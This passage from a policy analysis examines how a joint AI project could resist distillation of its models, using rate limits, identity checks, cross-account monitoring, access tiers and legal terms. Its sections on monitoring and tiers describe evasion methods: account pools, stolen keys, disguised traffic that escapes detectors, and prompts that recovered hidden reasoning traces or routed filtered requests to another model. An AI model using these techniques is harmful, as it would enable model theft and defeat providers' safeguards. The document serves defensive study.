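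Even a tiny $p$ rules out only coincidence. *DITTO* (2025) notes that others have largely erased inherited marks, and shows that someone can imitate a provider's mark. A developer's model could also pick up the mark by accident from web pages, which is how DeepSeek said V3 might have learned from OpenAI's answers. A match would be a good reason to investigate a developer, but would not prove that the developer broke the project's rules.

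### What would change in a joint project

A joint project with no equal rival could make its answers worse without losing its users, but the cost to them might be greater than it sounds. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, a relative loss of 10% takes it to 81%, and the number of wrong answers almost doubles. (How members would react to this is an inference.)

Member states would also have paid for the model. They might tolerate summaries, because users can see that they are getting a summary. Secret alterations are harder to justify. A finance ministry that relied on a bad forecast could not tell whether the model had made an ordinary mistake or the project had distorted its answer. Once members knew that some answers were altered, they might blame the project for mistakes it hadn't caused.

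The project could publish its methods for altering answers, but distillers would then know what to remove from the answers. It might instead announce only that it alters some answers, and let inspectors from several members approve the methods in confidence. Governments without an inspector would have to trust the inspectors' approval.

A false suspicion would be worse, because Ngo and Chattopadhyay's method has to alter about three-quarters of a suspect's answers to work well. If the suspect were an innocent government laboratory, its government could see this as sabotage, or as an accusation of theft that it had no chance to answer. An open refusal would warn a real distiller sooner, but an innocent laboratory could appeal it.

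Diao and colleagues' method seems better suited to a joint project because it doesn't involve accusing anyone. However, if each hospital in a national health service had its own account, two hospitals that each asked their first question on a subject could get matching answers, including matching mistakes, which would make a second opinion from the other hospital less useful. The project could give registered health services new random numbers for every request, though distillers would then have a reason to obtain a registered account.

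All the student models in these experiments trained on the teacher model's text, so the results are weak evidence about a developer that uses the project's model to grade its own student model's attempts. The project would have to give wrong grades to interfere with that, and schools that used the model to grade essays could also get wrong grades.

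## Rate limits, identity checks and detection across accounts

A joint project could limit how many of its models' answers an outside developer can collect, rather than change the answers themselves. The simplest way is a rate limit, which caps the requests or tokens one account may use in a given period. Anthropic's figures show that this does little against a developer with thousands of accounts.

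| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, reported in February 2026 | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 in total |
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 a day |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 a day |
| Moonshot's relay of its customers' requests, 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | Under 6 a day |

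A limit of 100 exchanges a day would have forced Alibaba to use about 30,000 accounts on its busiest day, but it would not have affected Moonshot's relay. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) uses a log of public chatbot conversations in which a typical active account sent about five queries a day. A coding tool can send more than that for a single task, so Moonshot's accounts sent fewer queries than those of many honest customers.

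If a developer wants $D$ exchanges in $T$ days and each account can send $q$ a day, the number of accounts it needs is

$$N = \frac{D}{qT}$$

An account that collects 20 examples a day would have 1,800 after 90 days. At that rate, it would take about 445 accounts to collect the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to train its smaller models. The 1,000 examples behind the s1 model would take one account, and the full pool of 59,000 would take 33. *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* (Paganini, 2026) reports that StepFun allegedly had software that helped it get round rate limits by spreading requests over pools of accounts.

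### What an identity costs

If each account costs $c$ to set up, the developer pays $cN = cD/(qT)$ for accounts. Halving the limit or doubling the price of an account would double this total. The limit can't fall very far, because it also applies to honest users. At 20 questions a day, a researcher would need 66 days to run a model on GSM8K's 1,319 test questions. The price of an account can rise much further, since an honest user pays it only once.

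Closing accounts quickly makes the price of each identity matter more. If each account lasts $L$ days, the developer needs $D/(qL)$ accounts over the campaign. The table compares identities priced at 30 cents and at 300 dollars, assuming 20 exchanges per account per day.

| Exchanges wanted | Life of each account | Accounts needed | Total at 30 cents (US dollars) | Total at 300 dollars (US dollars) |
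|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90 days | 1 | 0.30 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 1 day | 50 | 15 | 15,000 |
| 800,000 | 90 days | 445 | 134 | 134,000 |
| 800,000 | 1 day | 40,000 | 12,000 | 12 million |
| 151 million (Alibaba's total) | 90 days | 84,000 | 25,000 | 25 million |
| 151 million | 1 day | 7.6 million | 2.3 million | 2.3 billion |

The lower price is realistic for the weakest checks. Many websites send a code to a phone number to confirm that an account belongs to a real person. The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025) reports that throwaway numbers typically cost under 30 US cents. University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index that tracks these prices for more than 500 platforms. An account with an AI company may also need a working payment card, so it probably costs more.

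Accounts that have passed stricter checks are also for sale. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a shop selling "high trust" advertising accounts for up to €300, and another selling social media accounts that had apparently passed China's real-name check. Neither listing offered access to AI models, but sellers could supply distillers with verified accounts in the same way. Even at $300 each, 445 accounts would cost only about 2% of the $5.6 million that DeepSeek quoted for V3's computing time. Expensive identities would hinder a campaign much more if it were huge or if the provider kept closing its accounts.

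### Identity checks and institutional accounts

Checking official documents would stop most cheap bulk sign-ups, but not someone using a stolen API key, because the key is tied to a real customer's identity. Anthropic lists stolen keys among the tools of proxy resellers.

The check would also turn away people without accepted documents and people in countries the project doesn't serve. Some of them would probably go to resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial services that misstate which model they sell, attributes their growth partly to researchers and students who can't get official access or can't afford it. A strict check could therefore enlarge the reseller market that distillers hide in.

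Identity checks reduce users' privacy because an organisation that several governments control would hold a file linking legal names to questions about illness, debt or politics. The project could reduce this problem by asking a national identity office to confirm only that an applicant is a real person with no other account, but it would then need that office's help to trace a suspect.

Institutional accounts let a university, hospital or company register once and answer to the project for its staff. They make throwaway accounts less useful. They could also protect individuals, if the institution kept the list of names and passed on only numbers. But self-employed people, amateur programmers and very new companies might have no institution to vouch for them. Fraudsters also target schemes that make registration easier. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research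 programmes and start-ups because people setting up false accounts exploited those routes most often.

Collection is also easy to hide within a large institution's traffic. A university with 30,000 students and staff, each allowed 20 exchanges a day, would have a daily allowance of 600,000. One laboratory using 1% of that could collect 800,000 exchanges in about 19 weeks.

### Quotas, resale and records

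A national quota would cap a country's total use, however many accounts its developers opened. For a country with full access, the quota would have to be very large. Ten million people each having 20 exchanges a day would need a quota of 200 million a day, which is more than Alibaba's entire campaign. A developer collecting 800,000 exchanges over 90 days would use about 0.004% of the quota for that period.

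Small quotas would restrict developers more. If a non-member state had 50,000 exchanges a day for all its universities, the same campaign would use the whole quota for 16 days, and other users would notice. People in countries with small quotas would be worse off, since their governments would decide who got access and might well put their own laboratories first. The project would need to know only national totals, but a government dividing its quota would learn who used the model and how much.

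*Real Money, Fake Models* notes that official terms already forbid customers to resell or pass on API keys, and the market has grown anyway. To enforce a ban, the project could look for accounts that log in from many addresses or never pause for the night, two of the signs Paganini lists from the US agencies' advisory. An honest software company that builds a product on the model can show similar signs, because its account carries requests from thousands of customers. The project could license such companies and have them assign each end user an ID number. Small developers would then have more paperwork, and people could no longer use those products anonymously.

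The provider needs records to enforce most of these rules. Some business customers have a "zero data retention" agreement, under which the provider doesn't keep their exchanges. Anthropic says researchers linked to hostile states have abused such agreements, and that safe access to advanced biology requires at least some data retention. If a joint project kept every exchange for a year, its staff could search them for a distillation campaign after a suspiciously good rival model came out. But law firms and hospitals with strict confidentiality duties might then be unable to use the service. Under a milder rule, the project would delete the text early and keep only the times of requests, which are enough for some kinds of detection.

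### Patterns that no single request shows

SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists more signs from the advisory: accounts with similar registration and payment details, frequent switching between models, and thousands or millions of queries on one topic. Usage can also be far too high for the subscription, for example when a whole team shares one premium account. Repeated wording is another sign, as when Alibaba added the same fixed prompt to each request, which connected accounts that might otherwise have looked separate.

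Older monitors judge one account at a time. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) points out that this approach relies on an attacker's account containing a complete distillation attempt. It instead tests all the traffic in a period together.

Khilar's study used real chatbot logs to compare monitoring accounts separately with monitoring them as groups. Khilar's software turns each query into numbers that represent its topic and calculates how each account's topics differ from the previous month's traffic. It then searches for a group of accounts that differ in the same direction, and raises an alarm if the group stands out more than the most unusual groups of past weeks. Khilar added 50 accounts that sent questions from a mathematics dataset, each at an ordinary user's volume. Monitors that judged accounts separately caught almost nothing. The best group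 monitor caught the campaign in all 17 weeks of the final test, with a false-alarm rate of about 2%. When ordinary prompts made up half of each account's traffic, it still caught the campaign at least half the time.

These results may not carry over to a large service. The 50 accounts made up 14% to 50% of each group that Khilar tested, but they would make up only 0.05% of 100,000 customers. At shares of 2.5% or less, Khilar found no monitor that caught campaigns with few enough false alarms to be usable.

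The monitor also detects coordination, whatever its purpose. When a simulated honest team ran the GSM8K test from ten accounts, the best monitor raised an alarm every time. Students who all ask about the same homework form unusual groups too. Suppose honest groups that look exactly like a campaign turn up in a fraction $\pi$ of weeks, and the provider accepts false alarms in a fraction $\alpha$. No test of the queries can then catch the campaign in more than

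$$\frac{\alpha}{\pi}$$

of weeks. With $\alpha = 1\%$ and $\pi = 20\%$, that is 5%. This is the difficulty with relays like Moonshot's, since their questions come from real people.

Timing can help when the questions look innocent. In Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, the evidence is when each request arrived and when its answer finished. A distiller's program often has a few workers taking turns on many accounts, so when one account goes quiet, another soon becomes busy. Let $X_i$ be the number of requests that account $i$ has in progress. Khilar calculates

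$$R = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\left(\sum_i X_i\right)}{\sum_i \operatorname{Var}(X_i)}$$

If two accounts are independent and each is busy half the time, each has a variance of 0.25, their total has a variance of 0.5, and $R = 1$. If one worker alternates between them so that exactly one is busy at any time, the total never changes and $R = 0$.

Comparing request timing works best when the provider already suspects some of the accounts. In a simulated campaign where a fifth of the accounts were known, Khilar could rank the rest well above unrelated accounts within 20 minutes, for several common ways of distributing requests. But a legitimate company that spreads its work over several accounts produces the same pattern, so the provider can tell from timing that accounts share software, but not why. Some ways of distributing requests leave no such pattern.

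### Alarms after the answers have gone

Detection usually comes after the developer has collected many answers, because a pattern takes many requests to appear. The developer keeps those answers even if the account is closed. In Khilar's query-monitoring tests, the best monitor typically raised its first alarm within a week, but by then a very small student model had gained 8.8 points on GSM8K. It would have gained 15.9 points after about six weeks of queries at the same rate.

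Disguise lengthens the wait. If a week of traffic with a campaign differs from an ordinary week by an average of $I$ units of evidence, the best test needs about

$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{I}$$

weeks to reach a verdict. With $\alpha = 1\%$, that is roughly 9 weeks for $I = 0.5$ and 46 weeks for $I = 0.1$ (both values are invented). Disguise can also make the answers less useful. The campaigns that escaped all of Khilar's monitors kept at most 42% of the gain of the obvious one, though this comes from a single tiny student and one mathematics test.

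Anthropic caught MiniMax before MiniMax had released the model it was training, which Anthropic considered unusual. By then, MiniMax had already made more than 13 million exchanges. When Anthropic later banned one pool of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

Detection has since become faster. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says that new methods have cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (2026) adds that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack, and imposes tighter limits on accounts that keep trying. Bans that fast would push a distiller towards the one-day rows of the cost table. Anthropic also lost revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

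The 90 to 99% figure seems to cover reasoning traces, not answers in general, and it presumably leaves out any distillation that Anthropic can't recognise. Wallstreetcn reports that in Anthropic's tests, a student model trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, while one trained on summarised traces scored 71.8%. So a developer that gets only summaries can still train a capable student, though a weaker one.

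### Evidence from other providers

A distiller that splits its requests among model companies, cloud platforms and services that combine many models shows each of them only part of the pattern. They could put the parts together by sharing records. One company might notice a payment card, and another the hundreds of accounts that use it. A list of known accounts would also give a provider a starting point for finding others. When Khilar's query monitor started with 30% of a campaign's accounts, it identified 96–100% of the campaign's accounts, although Khilar had told it how large the campaign was.

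American companies already exchange some indicators, and Security Management reports that the White House planned in April 2026 to share information with them and help them coordinate. But SecureWorld notes that there is no established system for the exchange the agencies want, nor agreement on who would run it or what legal protection companies would need. Sharing also spreads mistakes, so if one company wrongly lists a laboratory's payment card and others act on it, the laboratory could lose access to all of those companies' models at once.

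### What a joint project could see

A joint project that ran all access itself would log every request in one place, without having to persuade competitors to share their logs. Its members could check applicants against company registers and tax records, which private companies can't easily do across borders. The project could probably make false identities expensive and find related accounts sooner than today's companies can. These are inferences from how the controls work. They would not hold if each country ran its own API, because each operator would have only its own logs. If private companies still sold similar models, distillers could also keep splitting their requests across providers.

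The single log would itself be a privacy risk. Khilar warns that monitoring whole populations can expose private information and flags legitimate evaluators as readily as distillers. Member governments might insist on keeping the text in their own countries and sharing only counts and timings, which would hide some of the repeated wording that reveals a cross-border campaign.

At this scale, the project would wrongly block many requests. Wallstreetcn reports that Anthropic's system for blocking attempts to extract reasoning has a false-positive rate under 0.1%. At a rate of 0.1%, a service that receives 200 million honest requests a day would wrongly block 200,000 of them. An appeals office could review only a small fraction of these individually, so it would have to concentrate on accounts the project had closed.

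A more basic weakness of state-backed identity is that a member state could shield its own laboratory. Because the government issues the identity documents, it could, at almost no cost, vouch for people or companies that don't exist. It could also decline to investigate when the project reports a suspect. Inspectors from other members could check a random sample of registered institutions and compare each one's use of the models with its size, but the government might refuse them entry on national security grounds, especially at a military laboratory. The project would then have to decide whether to restrict a founding member's access based on evidence that the member disputes.

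### Conversations bought from honest users

None of these controls would stop an honest user from selling a conversation afterwards. The user has one genuine account, stays within the limit and asks questions for ordinary reasons, so the project has nothing to detect. If 100 million people used the project's model and 0.1% of them sold 20 exchanges a day for 90 days, buyers would have 180 million exchanges, more than Alibaba collected. Many users might not know that their conversations were being sold, as with the proxy resellers that Anthropic described. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, calls such purchases "an elusive vector", even if direct attacks may be simple enough to stop.

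Bought conversations are less efficient as training material because the distiller can't choose the questions. In Khilar's log, about 1.5% of ordinary queries were useful mathematics questions. A developer that wanted 800,000 such questions from similar users would have to buy about 54 million exchanges. Conversations from professional programmers would contain a much higher share of useful coding work, and a buyer could seek out the services that programmers use.

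The project could forbid licensed services from storing or selling conversations, and inspect the larger services. That would reduce bulk sales by intermediaries, but not sales by users, who need to keep their answers to use them.

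## Access tiers for members, institutions and the public

A joint project can't stop people from keeping or selling the answers they get, but it can decide which answers each kind of user gets. An access tier is a class of users who receive a particular model, set of functions and level of checking. Private companies set up several tiers in 2026, mainly to keep hacking and biological abilities away from people who might misuse them. Any protection against distillation was mostly a by-product, so there is little evidence about it.

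### From structured access to trusted access

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argued that developers should let people use a model's abilities without giving them the model itself. This requires two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what, through software (the model refuses) or procedure (someone vets the user). Reproduction controls stop users from building their own version without those restrictions. Shevlane listed distillation as a threat, calling it "model stealing", and suggested query quotas as a defence.

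The argument depends on the difference between sharing a tool and sharing information. People who receive the information behind a dangerous technology tend to learn either too little to use it at all or enough to use it for anything, and nobody can take the information back. A developer that gives people access to a tool can watch how they use it and withdraw an ability that proves dangerous. Distillation blurs this difference because each answer from a model is both a use of the tool and information that helps to reproduce it.

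Early structured access mostly restricted what customers could use a model for. For GPT-3, OpenAI allowed keyword extraction, forbade spam and judged social media posts case by case. The programmes of 2026 also set different levels of access for different users. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber has three tiers: the public model, a version with looser filters for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, which has the fewest restrictions and is meant for authorised attacks that test a system's defences. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber in May.

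Anthropic separates its tiers almost entirely by safeguards. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5, which is open to the public, and Mythos 5, which is limited to selected partners, share the same underlying model. When Fable's filters block a request, the user gets a notice and an answer from an older model, Opus 4.8. Because the underlying model is the same, a distiller could get much of Mythos's general reasoning from Fable, even though some accounts describe Fable as smaller or less powerful.

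### What a tier can vary

A project can vary at least five things between tiers: which model users get, which subjects the model will discuss, how much of its reasoning they see, how long they wait for access after the project finishes the model, and who vouches for them.

Blocking a subject hinders honest users more than one might expect. Anthropic sets its filters to block some probably harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and it made this margin much larger for Fable than for earlier models. After Amazon researchers found a way past the filters in June, Anthropic trained a new filter that stops the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Blocking also gives only partial protection against distillation, since Anthropic's experiments suggest that a student model can gain hacking ability from exchanges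 on other subjects.

Returning only a summary of the reasoning has also not been enough to hide it. With the summary, Claude's API sends a coded reference that Anthropic's computers use to look up the full trace later in the conversation. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into full traces. Another developer asked Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into other languages. One developer ran over twelve thousand requests, each with a different technique, and used the few that worked in a larger campaign. Anthropic now prevents new API accounts from editing the messages that come before Claude's reasoning, which in effect puts them in a separate access tier.

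The remaining choices, about timing and who vouches for users, are as much political as technical. Anthropic's programme for Mythos shows some of the difficulties.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let selected organisations use Mythos Preview, the first restricted model, to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers could exploit them. The partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia, and about 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, according to Fortune (2026). Google and Nvidia train their own AI models, so Anthropic was already trusting some outside developers with its strongest model.

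Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare. They had to meet its security requirements before getting access. Anthropic looked for organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

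Glasswing is probably the nearest working example of selective international access to a frontier model. But a private company chose the partners, and no government had a right to join. European governments objected almost immediately. The Next Web reports that euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several EU countries demanded access after learning that Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments use. Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and officials from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. According to IAPP, a European Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission would secure access if necessary once its enforcement powers under the AI Act began in August.

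At the end of May, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports that the two sides were still negotiating how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model. A joint project would face the same issue with every government it served, because it can't look for distillation in traffic it isn't allowed to see.

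On 12 June the United States barred all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order included its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early partners, including Cisco and the security company Dragos, kept Mythos Preview, while ENISA was left without access. Two weeks after the order, the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June. American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first.

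ENISA began testing Mythos 5 about three months after Anthropic's offer. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that the agency may use the model only for defence and did not get the newer version, 5.1. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the first bodies outside the United States to test Mythos, reportedly did not get 5.1 either. Even CISA, the US government's own cyberdefence agency, got full access to Mythos Preview only in June, about two months after the launch, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) reports that a small number of Indian organisations got access but does not name them, so outsiders can't judge whether Anthropic chose them sensibly.

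The US order suggests that a member hosting a joint project's computers could order the project to cut off the other members' officials and perhaps most of the project's own staff, though this is an inference from a private company's experience. Even careful access tiers would then have little effect unless the treaty restrained the host.

### Mythos, Fable and the distillers

Anthropic reported in September that it had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. Restricted access probably stopped the usual kind of campaign, because nobody can open thousands of fake accounts for a model with no public sign-up. Restricted access is much less certain to stop a more patient distiller.

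Glasswing had only about 200 organisations, and most had joined within the previous few months. Suppose that one organisation in 1,000 would leak answers to a distiller during that time, and that they behave independently. The chance of no leaks among 200 is

$$0.999^{200} \approx 0.82$$

Seeing no attempts is therefore expected even if the partners were not especially trustworthy. It does make high leak rates unlikely, since a rate of 1.5% would produce no leaks only about 5% of the time. If Anthropic would notice only half of all leaks, seeing none rules out only rates above about 3%.

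Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools. At one leak per 1,000 users, an access tier with 200,000 users would produce 200 leaks.

Distillers may also have had little reason to attack Mythos once the same underlying model was publicly available as Fable. Some attempts could go unseen, because a distiller who buys saved answers from a partner's employee never sends Anthropic a request. Anthropic's published cases may be incomplete even for public models. Its September report describes an attempt on Fable by only one distiller, Zhipu, but the three US security agencies say that Moonshot trained on significant amounts of data from Fable 5.

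Zhipu's attempt is better evidence because Anthropic could watch a distiller try and fail. Zhipu's researchers used public data on software flaws to write hacking challenges, and wanted a strong model to solve them. After Fable's filters made them give up on it, they sought solutions from another American company's best model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade those solutions. Zhipu may therefore still have got the training data it wanted. Anthropic could also see only the accounts it had connected to Zhipu.

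Biologists have reacted to filters similarly. One platform for life scientists automatically sent requests that Claude would refuse to a more permissive competitor. A bird-flu researcher used only two of Claude's weaker models, and Anthropic judged that the help was mostly clerical. Moving users to a weaker model can therefore reduce what they gain, as long as they can't get answers from another model as strong as the original. A joint project would need to apply the filters to its older models too, or withdraw them, because a distiller can use whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards.

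### A scheme with four tiers

The following scheme is invented, but it combines controls that companies already use with some that only a joint project would need.

| Tier | Wait after a model is finished | Subjects | Reasoning shown | Who vouches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 6 months | No dangerous biology or hacking | Summary | Nobody, beyond ordinary account checks |
| Verified institutions | 3 months | Filters lifted in one approved field | Summary; full traces on the project's premises | A national registrar and the project |
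| Member governments | 1 month | All | Summary; full traces on the project's premises | The government itself |
| Project staff | None | Whatever the job requires | Full traces | The project's own security vetting |

The public tier would bring most of the economic benefit because it would serve clinics, schools and small companies that have no special status. It would also be the easiest to attack, through false accounts and bought conversations. To protect it, the project would rely on the wait, the summaries and the identity checks, and would keep the most dangerous subjects out of the answers.

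Verified institutions could do work that the public filters would block, such as repairing a power grid's software or developing a vaccine. A distiller would probably gain this access through a stolen key, a member of staff or an institution that exists mainly on paper. Limiting each institution to one field would reduce the loss from any single leak. For instance, a hospital's security team would have no access to restricted work on viruses. The project could also make permission expire each year, so that a laboratory that had closed or changed owners wouldn't keep it.

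Member governments would use the newest released model for public services, defence and their own safety tests. Early access would give them time to repair systems before the public could use the same abilities. Leaks would probably go from a ministry to a laboratory owned by the same government, and ordinary account checks can't stop that.

Project staff need access to unfinished models and full traces to study whether the models are safe. An employee could copy the models' answers in bulk or later join a rival, but might prefer to take research methods or weights. The project could keep staff work on its own machines, log it, and require a second person to approve large exports.

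### Delayed release and supervised work

The earlier model of the project's lead extends easily to several tiers. Outsiders need $L$ months to match a new model alone. Tier $i$ gets the model after $d_i$ months, and a distiller who uses that tier needs another $c_i$ months to match it:

$$\text{lead} = \min\left(L,\; \min_i\,(d_i + c_i)\right)$$

Suppose $L = 12$ and distillation takes 4 months through the public tier, 8 through the institutions and 10 through the governments, because the last two tiers are harder to enter. The three routes give leads of 6 + 4 = 10, 3 + 8 = 11 and 1 + 10 = 11 months. The project's lead is the shortest of these, 10 months, and a longer wait for the public would increase it slightly. But if one member's laboratory can distil through its government in 4 months, the lead falls to 1 + 4 = 5 months, and making the public wait a full year would not increase it.

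Anthropic released Fable to the public less than three months after judging that no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic also expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, so a much longer wait would have given little protection. Distillers act almost as soon as a model is available. MiniMax, for example, redirected nearly half its traffic within a day. Delaying a tier's access by a month therefore adds at most about a month of lead, and every honest user in that tier must also wait that month.

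Supervised work can help where a delay would do too much harm. A visiting scientist would use the newest model, or read its full traces, in a room at the project's offices and take away only what a reviewer had approved. If each exchange is about 1,500 words and a reviewer reads 250 words a minute, the reviewer could check 80 exchanges in an eight-hour day. At that rate, the 59,000 exchanges that the s1 researchers collected would take more than 700 working days to check, but the 1,000 of them used to train their best-known model would take only 13. A visitor who selected the exchanges inside the room could therefore leave with a small and very useful set. To prevent this, the project would have to let visitors take out only findings, not transcripts, which suits a safety test better than a programming job.

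Shevlane suggests a version that requires no visit, in which a researcher sends the developer a program that analyses the model and gets back only the results. This would be cheaper for a distant university. It works when researchers know in advance what they want to measure, but not when they need to explore the model.

### A member government with its own laboratory

A member government might have full access for its ministries and also run a national AI laboratory outside the project. Even if the project barred the laboratory from opening accounts, the laboratory could train on the ministries' exchanges with the models. If 500,000 civil servants each made 20 requests a day, they would generate 151 million exchanges, the number Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, in about 15 days. Ministries often have good reasons, including legal ones, to keep records of these exchanges. The laboratory would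 only need a copy of the records, and the project would see nothing except ordinary government work.

Rules about purpose help little here because each request had a proper purpose when the official made it. The project could keep the answers on its own computers and let officials export documents one at a time. That might be acceptable for drafting reports, but not for software that a ministry has to run itself or for military systems that must work without a connection. Many governments would also refuse to leave their secrets on computers that other countries help control.

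Inspecting the laboratory's training data would address the problem more directly. It would work best if the laboratory were civilian and the government wanted to prove its good faith, but a military laboratory would probably refuse.

Glasswing is a partial precedent because Google and Nvidia had access to Mythos Preview while developing their own models. Both companies have a lot to lose from breaking a contract or being sued in an American court. A state laboratory has less to fear from either, so whether it refrained from distillation would depend more on its government's binding obligations.

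The most promising option is probably to permit some distillation. Belfield's partnership would let national projects join, which would remove the rival laboratory. A government that wants to keep its laboratory could accept inspections in return for a licence to distil models, limited to named purposes or to models more than a year old. The project would still lose some of its lead, but it could at least observe the loss. Other members would want the same licence, though, and each licensed laboratory would hold a strong student model that someone could steal. If a member insisted on full access, an independent laboratory and no inspections, no version of the scheme would prevent leakage. The project would have to plan for a shorter lead or give that member less access.

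### The fairness objection

A joint project is supposed to share advanced AI more widely, and critics could fairly complain that tiers bring back the old hierarchy. Rich members would get the newest model first, large institutions would pass the checks more easily, and everyone else would get what was left. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) presents structured access as a way for academics to study models they couldn't afford to build, but raises a similar concern about how to avoid worsening existing inequalities.

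Exclusion can also defeat the project's purpose. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that European politicians worried about an American "kill switch" after the June order. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* says that the episode strengthened the political case for European alternatives and that Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable does. A country that can't rely on its access has a reason to build its own models, and distillation is one of the cheaper ways to begin.

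Shevlane replies that open access doesn't spread power as evenly as people assume. It gives each user the freedom to use a technology, but no say in the rules for everyone else. It may also help the powerful most, because they already have the money, data and legal authority to exploit the technology. In Shevlane's analogy, making handcuffs widely available doesn't give everyone the power to arrest people.

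Tiers can also be narrow and temporary. Under the hypothetical scheme, a clinic in a non-member state would get the same underlying model five months after a member's health ministry, with the dangerous subjects removed. That delay is tolerable for most medical paperwork but would be much harder to justify during an epidemic or after someone found a serious flaw in the clinic's software. The project could make exceptions for emergencies.

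Admission rules could be fairer than Glasswing's too. A test based on whether an attack could affect 100 million people favours large software suppliers, and a water company serving most of a country of five million people would fail it. The project could instead consider the share of a country's population at risk. It could also publish its criteria and hear appeals. The European Commission (2026) seems to want this, since it calls for clear and transparent conditions of access. Admitting more institutions would create more routes for leakage, but turning them away would leave hospitals and utilities less protected.

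Shevlane's reply is weakest for people who have no vote, because it assumes that governments or some other public body can set the rules of access, so that people have a say even if they can't use everything. Under the Intelsat draft, countries that stayed out could buy access but would have no vote on who belonged in which tier. Giving those countries seats on the body that decides admissions would answer part of the objection, and the project would give up much less capability than if it opened the top tiers to everyone.

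## Terms of service, national law and treaty duties

A joint project would need rules about what people may do with its models' answers, in addition to access tiers that decide who gets them. Private companies put such rules in their terms of service, the contract a user accepts when opening an account. In Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, trade-secrets lawyer Sarah Tishler quotes OpenAI's ban on developing "imitation frontier AI models" and says Anthropic's terms contain similar restrictions. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) describes another common clause, which bars actual or potential competitors from training on a company's outputs.

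OpenAI's wording and a clause about competitors would cover different developers. OpenAI's phrase concerns the kind of model, so it probably doesn't cover a small model that reads X-rays, and a developer could argue that a student model isn't an "imitation" if GPT only graded its attempts. A clause about competitors could cover both models, but might miss a military laboratory that sells nothing. A joint project would probably worry most about that laboratory, so it would do better to define the forbidden training than to list excluded customers.

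### Users who never agreed, and proof of training

By early 2025, Henderson and Lemley had found no model developer that had sued for damages or a court order to enforce such terms. Companies had only suspended accounts.

Terms of service bind only the people who agreed to them. A developer who trains on answers that a user posted on a website has promised the provider nothing. A laboratory that buys saved transcripts is in much the same position, even if the reseller broke its own contract by selling them. If someone opens an account with false details, the provider has a contract with that person but may not be able to show who they are.

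As Tishler points out, the provider also has to prove that the developer trained on the answers and didn't just use them for testing. When Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had partly distilled OpenAI's models, he added that using other AIs to "validate" one's own was standard practice. Validation, like distillation, involves sending many structured queries and saving the answers.

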